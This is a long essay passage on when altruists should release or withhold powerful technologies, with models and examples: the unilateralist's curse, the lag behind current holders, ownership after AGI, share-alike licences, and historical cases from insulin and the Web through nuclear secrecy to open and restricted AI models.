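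Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with new technologies, badly regulated industries and small risks of extreme harm. In the 1920s, no effective regulator existed to stop the sale of leaded petrol, so its designer should have been much more careful. On this view, an altruist who publishes the recipe for a drug doesn't have to be certain that the drug is safe if regulators will test it before anyone can sell it, but there is no such safeguard for a weapon recipe, which people can use to do harm without a regulator's approval.

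Historical cases are a harder problem for the principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Under the principle, it seems he should have kept quiet. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues admit that it also seems Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church. They concede that following the principle in the past might have made the world worse, since much of what we now regard as progress came from people who defied their contemporaries.

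"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives several replies to the objection that people who acted alone have sometimes been right. We may remember the mavericks who were right and forget those who did damage. Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the public, which might have wanted him to leak the Pentagon Papers. People in the past may also have been so afraid of authority that they acted alone too rarely, in which case the curse, which makes unilateral action more common, brought them closer to the right amount of independence.

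Suppose four altruists are still too timid and all underestimate the value of release by 1. They already behave as if they had adopted the best bar, and there is a 94% chance that at least one of them releases a technology worth +1. If they read about the unilateralist's curse and raise their bar by another 1, that chance falls to 50%, so advice that would be correct for accurate altruists would be harmful here.

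In the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein (2020) argues that people still have plenty of reasons not to act alone, including loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding anything better to do. He thinks a general rule in favour of conformity would slow progress, and would rather have people argue about specific harms. His examples of good people acting alone include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery.

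These examples are weak evidence against the curse because Schindler and Tubman opposed people with terrible values, whereas the curse is about people who want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. One commenter made a similar point about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers. Other commenters thought that technology was becoming more likely to do irreversible damage, so a good record might not continue. Somebody replied that people in every age could have said the same.

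Hornbein accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for caution but thinks people already understand the danger, and that altruists who act alone are therefore at most a small part of it. But in at least one worrying case, a team of researchers made the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome. Lewis, Allen and colleagues point out in *It Only Takes One* (2024) that other researchers might have held back because of the danger of biological weapons.

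### Too little release and too much

The volunteer's dilemma suggests that a group of altruists will release too little, and the unilateralist's curse suggests that it will release too much. They differ because in the volunteer's dilemma everyone agrees that release is good but whoever does it suffers some personal loss, while in the curse the holder loses nothing by releasing but nobody knows for certain whether release is good.

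Real holders often face both problems. Suppose the same fifteen altruists are each right 75% of the time, and whoever releases the technology has to pay for it. Those who think release is good assume that all the others do too, and each hopes that somebody else will pay. The formula for the volunteer's dilemma then gives the chance that each of them releases it. The table shows the results at different costs.

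| Cost, as a share of the value she expects | Chance that she acts if she thinks release is good | Chance the group releases a bad technology | Chance it withholds a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | almost zero |
| 0.1% | 39% | 79% | 1% |
| 11% | 15% | 43% | 18% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 57% |
| 90% | 1% | 3% | 92% |

If the cost of release is close to zero, the curse dominates and the group releases almost anything, but if the cost is very high, the dilemma dominates and the group withholds even good technologies. At a cost of about 11%, each holder's reluctance to bear it makes her release almost exactly as often as the forum post recommends. The group then makes the fewest mistakes, although none of its members has considered what the others' not releasing the technology implies.

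A fine for releasing a technology could therefore improve the decisions of a group of strong altruists, but the same fine might stop weak altruists from releasing anything. More generous holders release more good technologies but also more bad ones. In the first worked example, release costs the holder 50 and brings others an expected 1,000. If all fifteen holders are impartial, the cost is 5% of the value each expects, and they release a bad technology 52% of the time and withhold a good one 10% of the time. If they all give others' benefits a weight of 0.1, the cost is 50%, and they release a bad technology 17% of the time and withhold a good one 57% of the time.

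A holder may also hesitate because she fears blame. Lewis and colleagues ran eight experiments with a total of 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. People often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. They also sometimes declined to act when acting looked good, because they didn't want sole responsibility if it went wrong.

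The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this excess most when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A powerful technology with four or five holders may fit that description. If fifty thousand people can download it and pass it on, each will probably feel much less responsible.

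## Whether a released technology stays available

Once an altruist has published the recipe for a technology, nobody can erase that knowledge, but people can still lose the use of the technology. They may be unable to buy the ingredients, or somebody with a newer version may make theirs useless.

### What people need besides the recipe

A drug factory needs ingredients, electricity, trained chemists and a government that lets it sell the drug. Anyone who controls one of these can take much of the benefit of a release, or prevent that benefit altogether.

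Suppose 100 patients want a drug, and the most each would pay ranges evenly from nothing to £100. Production costs are small enough to ignore. One firm has the recipe, and another owns the only source of an essential ingredient. If each firm charges whatever earns it the most, the supplier charges £50 for enough ingredient to treat one patient, the drug firm charges £75 for the drug, and 25 patients buy it.

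Then the drug firm publishes the recipe, and new factories compete until the drug costs no more than the ingredient. The supplier still earns the most by charging £50 for the ingredient, so the drug's price falls to £50. Fifty patients now buy it, twice as many as before, but the other half still go without, even though the drug costs almost nothing to make. The release also doubles the supplier's income, from £1,250 to £2,500.

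That supplier only wants money. A supplier that sells a competing drug might refuse to supply the factories at all, and a government might ban them.

Someone can undo a release faster if people must often renew what they need to use the technology. Chemists keep their skills for decades, but a factory may have only a few weeks' worth of ingredients. Freitas's desktop factories, for example, would stop as soon as somebody turned off the gas.

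Whether a released technology stays available also depends on how many suppliers each input has. Suppose a technology needs four inputs, each from a single supplier, and each supplier has a 5% chance every year of cutting people off for good. The chance that people can still use the technology after ten years is 13%. With three independent suppliers for each input, it is 77%. An altruist may therefore do more good by paying for a second supplier of an input than by improving the technology itself.

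### When the holders move ahead

The holders may also keep improving the technology after the release. Say that their version doubles in capability every *T* months, and that the public has the version they had *L* months ago. The holders' version has doubled *L*/*T* times since then, so the public has

2^(−*L*/*T*)

of the holders' capability.

If the technology doubles in power every 6 months (*T* = 6) and the public is 12 months behind (*L* = 12), the public has a quarter of the holder's power. An altruist who publishes every new version after a year keeps the public at a quarter. If she instead publishes a single version that is a year old and then stops, three years later the public is 48 months behind and has 0.4% of her power.

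The public's version of a technology doesn't get worse when somebody invents a better one. A vaccine, for example, still protects people just as well. But having an older version matters a great deal when people use the technology against each other, as with weapons, trading software or tools for breaking into computers.

Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI, has estimated *L* for AI models. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports that the best models anyone could download were about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025. Its latest overall estimate, from May 2026, is an average lag of four months since January. In October 2026, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills.

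Many people also lack the computers to run the largest open models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the best AI by a year or less. For someone who has to use a home computer, *L* may therefore be closer to a year.

None of these figures is a value for *T*. Epoch AI also puts the overall gap at eight points on its capability index, but a point on the index isn't a fixed fraction of a model's ability. The table therefore uses three values of *T*.

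| Lag | Share if *T* is 4 months | Share if *T* is 12 months | Share if *T* is 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 79% | 89% |
| 7 months | 30% | 67% | 82% |
| 12 months | 13% | 50% | 71% |

The true lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post comparing public and private tests, finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be measurement error, because some companies that host open models run them badly.

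The lag has stayed short because companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai keep publishing new models. If they all stopped and nobody improved the existing models, *L* would grow by a month every month. With a *T* of 12 months, the public's share would fall from 79% to 20% in two years. One altruistic release doesn't keep AI widely available for long if people need a model close to the best.

### Hostile holders

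Sharing a technology doesn't protect anyone from the other people who have it. If one holder gives everyone a home and another wants the land, people may lose those homes.

The usual reply is that a hostile holder would gain little by attacking. He may already have so much that ordinary people's property is hardly worth taking, and its owners could do some damage while he took it.

Suppose people own things worth 50 to him, and that with the latest technology they could do him 200 worth of damage. If the damage they can do is proportional to their share of his capability, and he is sure to win, an attack pays when

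50 > 200 × 2^(−*L*/*T*).

That happens once they are more than two doublings behind, which takes two years if *T* is 12 months. Recipients can defend what they have as long as they keep up, but a single old version eventually isn't enough.

His wealth makes less difference than the reply assumes. If he becomes a thousand times richer, people's property may matter a thousand times less to him, but so may the damage they can do. The relative importance of the two stays the same unless people can threaten something he can't replace, such as his life.

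A little altruism makes much more difference. Suppose an attack would kill people who value their lives at a million. A holder with an altruistic weight of 0.0001 counts this as a loss of 100, more than the 50 he would gain, so he leaves even defenceless people alone. If his weight is −0.0001, because he mildly enjoys other people's suffering, an attack is worth 150 to him. He then attacks once people are about five months behind. He may also attack earlier if he fears they will catch up.

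Other holders could threaten to punish an attacker, but they have to find out about the attack first. Forethought's essay *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes an owner who keeps his side of a bargain with an owner in another galaxy for two million years before he can react to the other's cheating. The essay considers having superintelligent AI watch every spacecraft. Holders on Earth would find out about an attack much sooner, so their threats would be easier to believe.

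A sole holder who releases a technology has no hostile rival to begin with, although some of the recipients may become dangerous.

### Gifts and ownership

People who depend on a holder's generosity also have to worry that it will end. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, consider how to share the income from AI and robots that can do most people's work. They rank the options by how much control people get over the *capital*, meaning the machines, buildings and company shares that produce the income. The table lists their five options, from least control to most, and one way each could fail.

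| Arrangement | What people get | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | The owners stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | The government stops paying |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from shares that the state owns | The government keeps the income |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They sell the shares, or the state seizes them |
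| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines that they can shut down themselves | Somebody disables the switches |

Even selfish robot owners could keep giving to the public. In what Trammell and Ho call a "philanthropic equilibrium", the owners need each other's cooperation and cooperate only with those who give every year. An exclusion agreement uses the same mechanism for a worse purpose. But the owners could renegotiate at any time, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

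A basic income could fail too if Laine is right that states will treat people worse once they no longer need their labor. Strikes may have helped democracy and the welfare state grow after the Industrial Revolution, but people can't strike once robots do all the work. A kill switch would give people a similar power by letting them turn off the machines, although Trammell and Ho accept that a badly designed one would be immensely dangerous.

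They also think this account may be too gloomy. Rich countries already support many people whose work employers don't value highly, including old and disabled people. Rich people's taxes also help fund the courts that make other rich people pay their taxes.

Even a small risk adds up over time. Suppose people can have either a gift of £10,000 a year, with a 5% chance each year that it stops for good, or shares that bring in £6,000 a year, with a 1% chance each year that somebody seizes them. On average, the gift lasts 20 years and brings in £200,000 in total, while the shares last 100 years and bring in £600,000. The chance of still receiving the money after 50 years is 8% for the gift and 61% for the shares.

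People could use a cash income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give reasons for the state to give people capital instead of cash. People used to living on wages may save too little, and small investors may not have access to the best investments. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone, including those who would never have bought shares, from a few owners with armies of self-copying drones.

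A published recipe is harder to take back than shares, because a government can seize shares but can't collect every copy of a text. The risk is that people lose access to the factory and supplies they need to use the recipe. An altruist who publishes an AI model and also gives people shares in a data centre therefore does more for them than one who only publishes the model.

### Rich but permanently unequal

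Ownership can be secure and still very unequal. Astral Codex Ten describes how today's inequality might become permanent. If AI does all the work, nobody can get rich by working or by starting a company. If everyone also has equally good AI advice on investing, all fortunes grow at the same rate, so each person's share of the total stays the same.

The second condition may fail because everyone else's AI lags behind the holders'. If the holders earn 5% a year with their newer AI and everyone else earns 4% with older AI, the holders' fortunes grow 2.6 times as much as everyone else's over a century.

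Writers disagreed in 2026 about how much permanent inequality would matter if everyone were rich. In January, Alexander conceded in Astral Codex Ten that a neighbour's permanently bigger moon "might grate for some people". But he thought that going from a six-figure fortune to an eight-figure one before AI takes over would bring little except pride, and that people can have status that doesn't come mainly from money, as Dolly Parton and Malala Yousafzai do.

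A later argument concerned *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's detailed plan for the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue, people's wealth before AI partly determines who permanently owns distant galaxies, though even the poorest are rich by present standards. Critics object that resources might buy longer lives as well as luxuries.

If each doubling of wealth is worth the same, the difference between owning one galaxy and owning a thousand is about ten doublings, the same as between having $1,000 and having $1 million. Most of us already tolerate that difference, large as it is. But if people can turn resources directly into more years of life, the owner of a thousand galaxies lives a thousand times as long as the owner of one. Someone who accepts unequal ownership of moons could reasonably reject such unequal lifespans.

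The other disagreement is about power, which Alexander treats as separate from living standards. Power and living standards are hard to separate if very rich people can change the law. The richest people could then take away the poorest person's galaxy, just as they could stop giving a yearly gift.

One proposed remedy is to ban people from selling their share. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and a few owners ended up in control. A ban might have prevented this, but it would also have stopped a family from selling a voucher to pay for an operation. Governments could also hand out a small part of any new resources now and the rest over centuries, so a mistake in the first round wouldn't be permanent.

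All of this assumes that people will still respect property. *On Owning Galaxies* calls that a failure of imagination, and *Dos Capital* raises the same doubt about property on Earth in normal times. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* replied that AI might follow the rules its company wrote, in which case property could well survive. A legal title is worth having if it does, but if nobody enforces titles, people keep only what they can physically control, which is the argument for kill switches.

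### Licences that keep improvements open

An altruist who publishes software can try to stop other people from improving it in secret. She keeps the copyright and lets anyone use and change the program, provided that whoever passes on a changed version also passes on its source code under the same terms. The programmer Richard Stallman wrote the best-known of these *share-alike* licences, the GNU General Public License, in 1989. Users who follow such a licence never need her consent again, so publishing under one still counts as release.

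The condition applies only when somebody passes the program on. A company can improve the program, run it on its own computers and charge for the results without publishing anything. A stricter version, the Affero licence, also applies when people use an improved program over a network, but not when a company keeps its improved version entirely to itself.

Copyright protects the text of a program but not the idea behind it, so a competitor can study how the program works and write another. Similarly, copyright on a drug recipe doesn't stop a competitor from making the drug. The altruist could patent the drug and license the patent on share-alike terms, but patents usually expire after 20 years. Licences also depend on courts to enforce them, so a hostile state can ignore them.

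Share-alike terms can also discourage improvement, because a company that has to publish its work may earn too little from it. Suppose a technology under a share-alike licence doubles in capability every two years and everyone has the latest version. Without the licence, companies double its capability every year but keep each version secret for two years. People would be better off with the licence for the first four years. After that, they would be better off without it, because the two-year-old versions they could use would be more advanced than the latest version under the licence. If the companies never published their versions, the licence would always be better.

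### Conditions on help

Altruists may also attach conditions for the recipients' own good. Suppose an altruist has been sending free pills to a poor country and wants the country to train chemists who can make them. The table lists her payoff first and the country's second.

| | The country trains chemists | The country doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She sends pills | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| She sends nothing | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

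She prefers to send pills whatever the country does. The country knows this, so it saves the cost of training anybody. She ends up with 3, although she would rather have 4.

This is the *Samaritan's dilemma*, a term the economist James Buchanan seems to have introduced in 1975. If she could commit to helping only if the country trains chemists, the country would choose 3 over 1 and train them. But she may have to prove she means it by withholding pills for a year. She would lose 2 that year and gain 1 a year afterwards, so she would make up the loss in two years, though some patients might not live that long.

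Alain Marciano explains in ProMarket that Buchanan thought this takes "strategic courage", which he believed people had lost. Marciano adds that the dilemma disappears if the Samaritan is happy to give, or to see the other person better off, although one side still makes all the effort. He also admits that the evidence on whether help makes people less self-reliant isn't always clear. For example, a country may have no chemists because it lacks universities, rather than because it has come to rely on help.

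*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, a mathematical version of the argument, finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to hold firm. The holders most willing to share a technology may therefore be the worst at enforcing conditions on it.

Publishing the recipe partly avoids the dilemma because, unlike the pills, it's useless until someone in the country knows how to follow it. She could publish now and promise pills for five more years while the chemists train, but the country might still doubt that she would stop supplying them.

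The main objection to conditions is that they keep the holder in charge. Someone has to decide whether a country has done enough, and people who need a medicine will accept almost any terms. Suppose a holder reviews each country every year, and each time has a 10% chance of wrongly cutting off a country that has met her conditions. After ten years, about 35% of such countries still have access. If she instead reviews each country once and then hands over the recipe, 90% get it permanently.

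A selfish holder can also require a country to have trained chemists before it gets the recipe, and then keep finding fault with the chemists. An altruist can make this abuse harder by setting the conditions in advance and giving the recipe to an outside body to publish once that body decides the country has met them.

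## Cases in which holders shared or withheld

In 1923, the discoverers of insulin gave the University of Toronto the rights to their patent because they didn't want anybody to monopolise the drug. In 1993, CERN gave up all its rights to the World Wide Web's software, partly for the same reason. Altruists who share a goal can therefore choose opposite ways of reaching it. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb also disagreed about whether to publish their results.

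### The insulin patent

In January 1922, researchers in Toronto first treated a patient with insulin, which they had extracted from animal pancreas. Leonard Thompson, a young diabetic close to death, recovered after the injections. That April the research group wrote to the university's president to propose a patent, in a letter quoted in the University of Toronto's online exhibition *The Manufacture of Insulin*. They wanted to patent the process only so that nobody else could. Anyone would be free to make insulin, "but no one could secure a profitable monopoly." In January 1923, Frederick Banting, Charles Best and James Collip signed the patent over to the university for one dollar.

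The university restricted who could make insulin, though people often remember the episode as a gift to the world. *Patenting in the public interest* (Cassier and Sinding, 2008) describes how the university extended its patent to 25 countries and licensed only companies whose scientific staff and factories it had approved. It tested their insulin, vetted their advertising and could challenge their prices. If a company disagreed about a price, three auditors decided, and the company had to accept their verdict or give up the licence. The university took a 5% royalty, which helped to pay for research.

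The discoverers of insulin were divided over patenting it. Medical ethics at the time forbade doctors to profit from a treatment or restrict its supply, and Banting, a surgeon, kept his name off the first American application. He added it later because omitting a main inventor could have invalidated the patent. Edward Kendall, who had patented the thyroid hormone thyroxin, advised the group to go ahead. He saw no reason why someone who isolated a drug should earn less from it than the inventor of a wireless telephone. The group followed his advice to control manufacturers but not his advice to make money from the patent.

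Insulin's discoverers at the University of Toronto couldn't have supplied the drug alone. In the spring of 1922 Collip found that his method didn't work for large batches, and Toronto ran short of insulin. The university gave the American company Eli Lilly exclusive rights in the United States for a year in return for its help with production. Lilly soon improved the process and applied for a patent of its own. The university's patent adviser warned that this patent could give Lilly a monopoly on insulin made by any method.

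The university opposed Lilly's patent by supporting a rival claim from a researcher in St Louis, and Lilly surrendered the patent. In April 1923 the licensed companies agreed to hand over their patents on any improvements so that the others could use them. The university also refused to extend Lilly's exclusive rights to January 1924. Lilly had commercial reasons to accept these terms. It kept the university's scientific help, and sharing patents meant that no competitor could use a better process to keep it out of the market.

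The university could bargain because it could refuse a licence, a power holders give up when they release a technology. If the discoverers had published their method without a patent, Lilly might have controlled the improved version. Restricted access probably made insulin more widely available, but only while the patents lasted and the people in charge wanted it to.

### What happened to the price

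The university's basic patents had expired by 1942, but companies kept improving insulin and patenting the improvements. *Testimony for the Record* (Greene, 2018), a statement to the US Senate, lists longer-lasting insulins from the 1930s onwards, purer ones in the 1970s, human insulin made by bacteria in the 1980s and faster-acting versions in the 1990s. A vial of Lilly's Humalog cost $21 in 1996. By 2017 a month's supply cost $275, although the patent had expired.

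Three companies then made 99% of the world's insulin by volume, and Greene cites research suggesting that strong price competition requires at least four manufacturers. In one survey, more than a quarter of people with type 1 diabetes had rationed their insulin in the past year because of its cost.

Any company with a suitable factory could still have used Banting's method, but it no longer mattered much because patients and doctors had switched to better products. Murphy, Smith and colleagues found in *The Changing Insulin Affordability Landscape* that animal insulins made up less than 0.1% of American prescriptions between 2020 and 2026.

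American prices have come down since. Murphy and colleagues, whose report for the US government is favourable to that government's policies, estimate that people who paid cash or used assistance programmes spent an average of $213 on a month's supply in 2018 and $71 in 2025. The three big manufacturers cut their prices by 65% to 80% in 2024, according to the Times of San Diego, which credits public pressure and federal price caps. Murphy and colleagues also cite research on a change to Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, that was about to make high list prices expensive for the manufacturers. The companies could have cut prices for any of these reasons without becoming more generous.

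California decided to sell insulin under its own label, with the nonprofit manufacturer Civica arranging the supply. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced that five pens would cost no more than $55, or $11 each, from January 2026. *Estimated Sustainable Cost-Based Prices for Diabetes Medicines* reports that the charity Médecins Sans Frontières pays $2.14 for a pen of the same kind of insulin. It also cites an estimate that only half of the 63 million people who need insulin can get it. Insulin is still not widely available in the sense used here, a century after the one-dollar sale.

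### The World Wide Web

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, owned the Web software that Tim Berners-Lee had developed there. His colleague Cailliau recalls that in 1992 the two discussed charging a royalty for each installation, or buying the rights from CERN and starting a company. Neither idea was unusual, because many universities were then patenting their inventions to make money.

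The University of Minnesota owned Gopher, a rival system for finding documents on the internet that may have been more popular than the Web. In February 1993 it announced fees for some commercial uses. The fees weren't large, but The History of the Web describes an overnight change of mood. Users were outraged, and IBM said it wouldn't support any protocol with restrictive licensing.

On 30 April 1993, two CERN directors signed a declaration putting the basic Web software in the public domain. Under the terms quoted in *Licensing the Web* (Smith and Flückiger), CERN gave up all its intellectual property rights to the code and let anyone use, copy, change and distribute it. In *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain*, Berners-Lee (1993) told users that the release set no precedent for CERN's other software.

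Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today* gives a public-spirited reason for the decision to make the Web free. Berners-Lee and CERN worried that a company would take control of the Web, and believed that a crowd of enthusiasts with free access to the code would always stay ahead of such a company. But someone who cared only about the Web's success, and had just watched Gopher's users revolt, might also have made it free.

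CERN also gave up little by releasing the Web in 1993, since its work was physics. CERN Courier traces the decision to the organisation's founding, and CERN's 1953 convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Its directors therefore didn't have to be unusually generous, because the founders had settled much of the question forty years earlier.

Nobody tried to stop the release. Cailliau remembers fewer than 50 web servers in 1992, and CERN counts more than 500 by late 1993. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, and Mosaic, a browser that made the Web much easier to use, came out in 1993. The software has stayed free since. People still need a device and a connection, though, and the International Telecommunication Union estimates that about a quarter of the world's population was offline in 2025.

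### Szilard's plan for secrecy

Leo Szilard wanted altruists to agree to keep quiet. He had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933 and had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what he did next from private papers and interviews.

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, who had fled the Nazis, asked Enrico Fermi to keep further work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He had no sympathy for the other side, having left fascist Italy because its race laws affected his wife. Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

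On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. According to their surviving letters and cables, Szilard warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, but he asked for nothing definite and said only that he might send a cable later. When weeks passed without a cable, the French concluded that he had dropped the idea, and in March they published an important result.

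Fermi's team had found the same thing. At a meeting with Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller, Fermi argued against secrecy but agreed to accept the majority's decision. He asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper. Then Szilard learned that the French article was already out, and Fermi thought there was no longer a secret worth keeping. Szilard replied that the most important measurement was still unpublished.

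His friends then recruited supporters surprisingly fast. Two leading British physicists agreed to help, as did a laboratory in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along with the plan. Scientists would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date and delay printing, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wanted physicists in England, France and America to keep discussing their results privately. Under this plan, a group of friendly laboratories would control access to the results.

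In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account, Smyth notes that foreign-born scientists led the effort. He writes that American physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly knew what to do.

### Why Joliot published

On 31 March the group finally asked the French to join, and Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he also needed money to develop nuclear power, which he might not get if others published first. He and his colleagues expected power stations much sooner than bombs. An American news service had already reported related work, wrongly suggesting that others had beaten the French to their discovery.

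He also doubted that the plan could succeed. In April he told Szilard that he agreed with it in principle, but that it would work only if every laboratory able to do the research took part. This was a reasonable worry, because secrecy is a weakest-link good. If he thought that each of ten other laboratories had a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance of all ten doing so was only 35%. In that case, he would probably have lost the credit by staying silent without protecting anybody.

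Each side's doubts made the other's harder to overcome. The French might have taken the secrecy plan more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr rather than from two refugees they saw as outsiders, and Columbia University gave up on it after Joliot refused.

On 22 April the French published their next result, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the article may have encouraged Soviet research too. Weart thinks that Szilard had come "within an inch of success". That may overstate it, because one more agreement wouldn't have stopped somebody else from making the discovery, though it might have delayed it by some months.

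A year later, American physicists did censor themselves. Szilard withheld his own paper and persuaded others to do the same. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide a measurement showing that a common material would work in a reactor, but he kept it quiet after the head of his group also asked. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and spent the war relying on a much scarcer material. Weart writes that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published.

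Two physicists at Berkeley published a revealing paper that June without seeing its connection to bombs. The protests that followed helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee, run by scientists without government help, that within weeks was vetting all American work on fission before publication.

Secrecy was easier to arrange in 1940 because the war had already stopped researchers in France, Britain and Germany from publishing, so the Americans mostly had to persuade one another. They were also more frightened, since Germany was defeating France. Breit promised to eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates. Withholding can still hurt people early in their careers, and Szilard had suggested paying young physicists for the sacrifice.

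### Rotblat and Hall

By late 1944, two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American atomic bomb, were worried about what the United States might do with it. Joseph Rotblat resigned and kept the laboratory's secrets. Theodore Hall, who was 19, gave some of them to the Soviet Union.

Rotblat had already changed his mind once about secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues write that he realised in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible, and vowed to tell no one because he thought it a threat to mankind. When war broke out he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he told his colleagues. He later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb offensively. He could leave the project, but he couldn't take back what he had said in 1939, so he had lost the option value of keeping the idea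 secret.

Bostrom and colleagues say he triggered the British bomb project by himself. This probably overstates his influence, because another physicist, George Thomson, decided to warn the British government after reading the French paper that spring. Several people could have started the project, so one person's silence would have achieved little.

Hall said much later that he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly on the bomb. Nothing suggests that he spied for money. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government never charged him, because its evidence came from decoded Soviet telegrams and it wanted to keep the decoding secret. The government published the telegrams in 1995. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist at Los Alamos, had separately passed on much of the same information, so the Soviet Union would have had most of it without Hall.

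Hall ended one country's monopoly on nuclear weapons, perhaps a year or two early, but he didn't make them widely available or intend to. Nine states have them today, and building them still takes rare materials and large factories that governments watch closely.

It is hard to say whether he was right, even by his own standard. A second nuclear power might have stopped the first from using its weapons again, or it might have made a much larger war possible. The absence of a nuclear war since 1949 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the chance of one had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding one for the 77 years to 2026.

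### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, prepared an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Only a few governments had the secret, and none had published it. As Bostrom and colleagues explain, the magazine's staff thought that nuclear secrecy let a small elite set policy without public debate. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb, but thought undermining secrecy was worth that risk.

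The writer had pieced the article together without access to classified documents. The government still went to court, and in March a judge forbade the magazine to publish it. In September a newspaper printed similar material. The government then dropped its case, and the article appeared that November. This is another example of the best-shot problem, because an injunction against one publisher is useful only until a second one publishes.

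*The Progressive* wasn't a holder in the full sense, because it could pass on an idea but couldn't build a hydrogen bomb. Anyone who wanted to use the idea still needed a nuclear weapons programme. Nobody has shown that the article led a state to build a hydrogen bomb or made nuclear policy more democratic.

### Governments that shared nuclear technology

Governments have also helped other countries towards nuclear weapons. *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, examines why. Kroenig collected cases between 1951 and 2000 in which a state gave sensitive help to one without nuclear weapons, meaning that it shared a bomb design, supplied weapons-grade material or helped build a plant that could make some. He then compared pairs of possible suppliers and recipients, year by year, to see how the pairs where the supplier helped differed from the rest.

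He found that strategic interest explained the transfers best, and that economic motives explained much less. A state that could send its own forces to fight in a region had a lot to lose if a country there got the bomb, so it rarely helped. Weaker states had less to lose. States were also more likely to help their enemies' enemies, and more likely to help if they didn't depend on a superpower that might object. France, for example, helped Israel in the 1950s, when both were hostile to Egypt.

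A supplier that shares a technology for strategic reasons need not be altruistic, but it helps only the country it wants to strengthen. Its sharing can therefore give another country the technology without making it widely available.

The study covers fewer than two dozen transfers among a huge number of pairs of states, so reclassifying one or two could change the results. The disputed case is that of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig treats this as Pakistan's policy, while Pakistan's government maintained that Khan had acted on his own, which would make profit a likelier motive. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has argued that ordinary civilian nuclear cooperation, most of which Kroenig's definition excludes, also makes weapons programmes more likely. Kroenig also didn't try to measure altruism. His results show that states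 can share for other reasons, but not whether some leader also thought sharing would make the world safer.

### Open and restricted AI

AI companies give public-spirited reasons both for publishing their models and for restricting them. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that publishing models would stop a few companies from concentrating power. He also wrote that publishing Meta's models wouldn't hurt its revenue, because the company didn't depend on selling access to them. Meta's Llama licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which kept its biggest rivals from using the models freely.

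In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Muse Spark, the closed model of April 2026, is consistent with that warning, but also with Habibi's account of a selfish company that closes its best model once it has more to sell. In August 2026 Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models. Meta seems to be deciding model by model, and either safety or profit could explain its choices.

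Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the strongest cyber capabilities of their 2026 models. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. In September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cyber risk it calls "Critical". The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would at first limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

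Both companies are treating cyber tools roughly as Toronto treated insulin, while Zuckerberg's 2024 argument is closer to CERN's. A restriction like this also works only for a limited time. If open models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by six to seven months, as Epoch AI estimated, downloadable models would match the April version of Mythos Preview by about November 2026, giving the early users roughly half a year to repair what they could.

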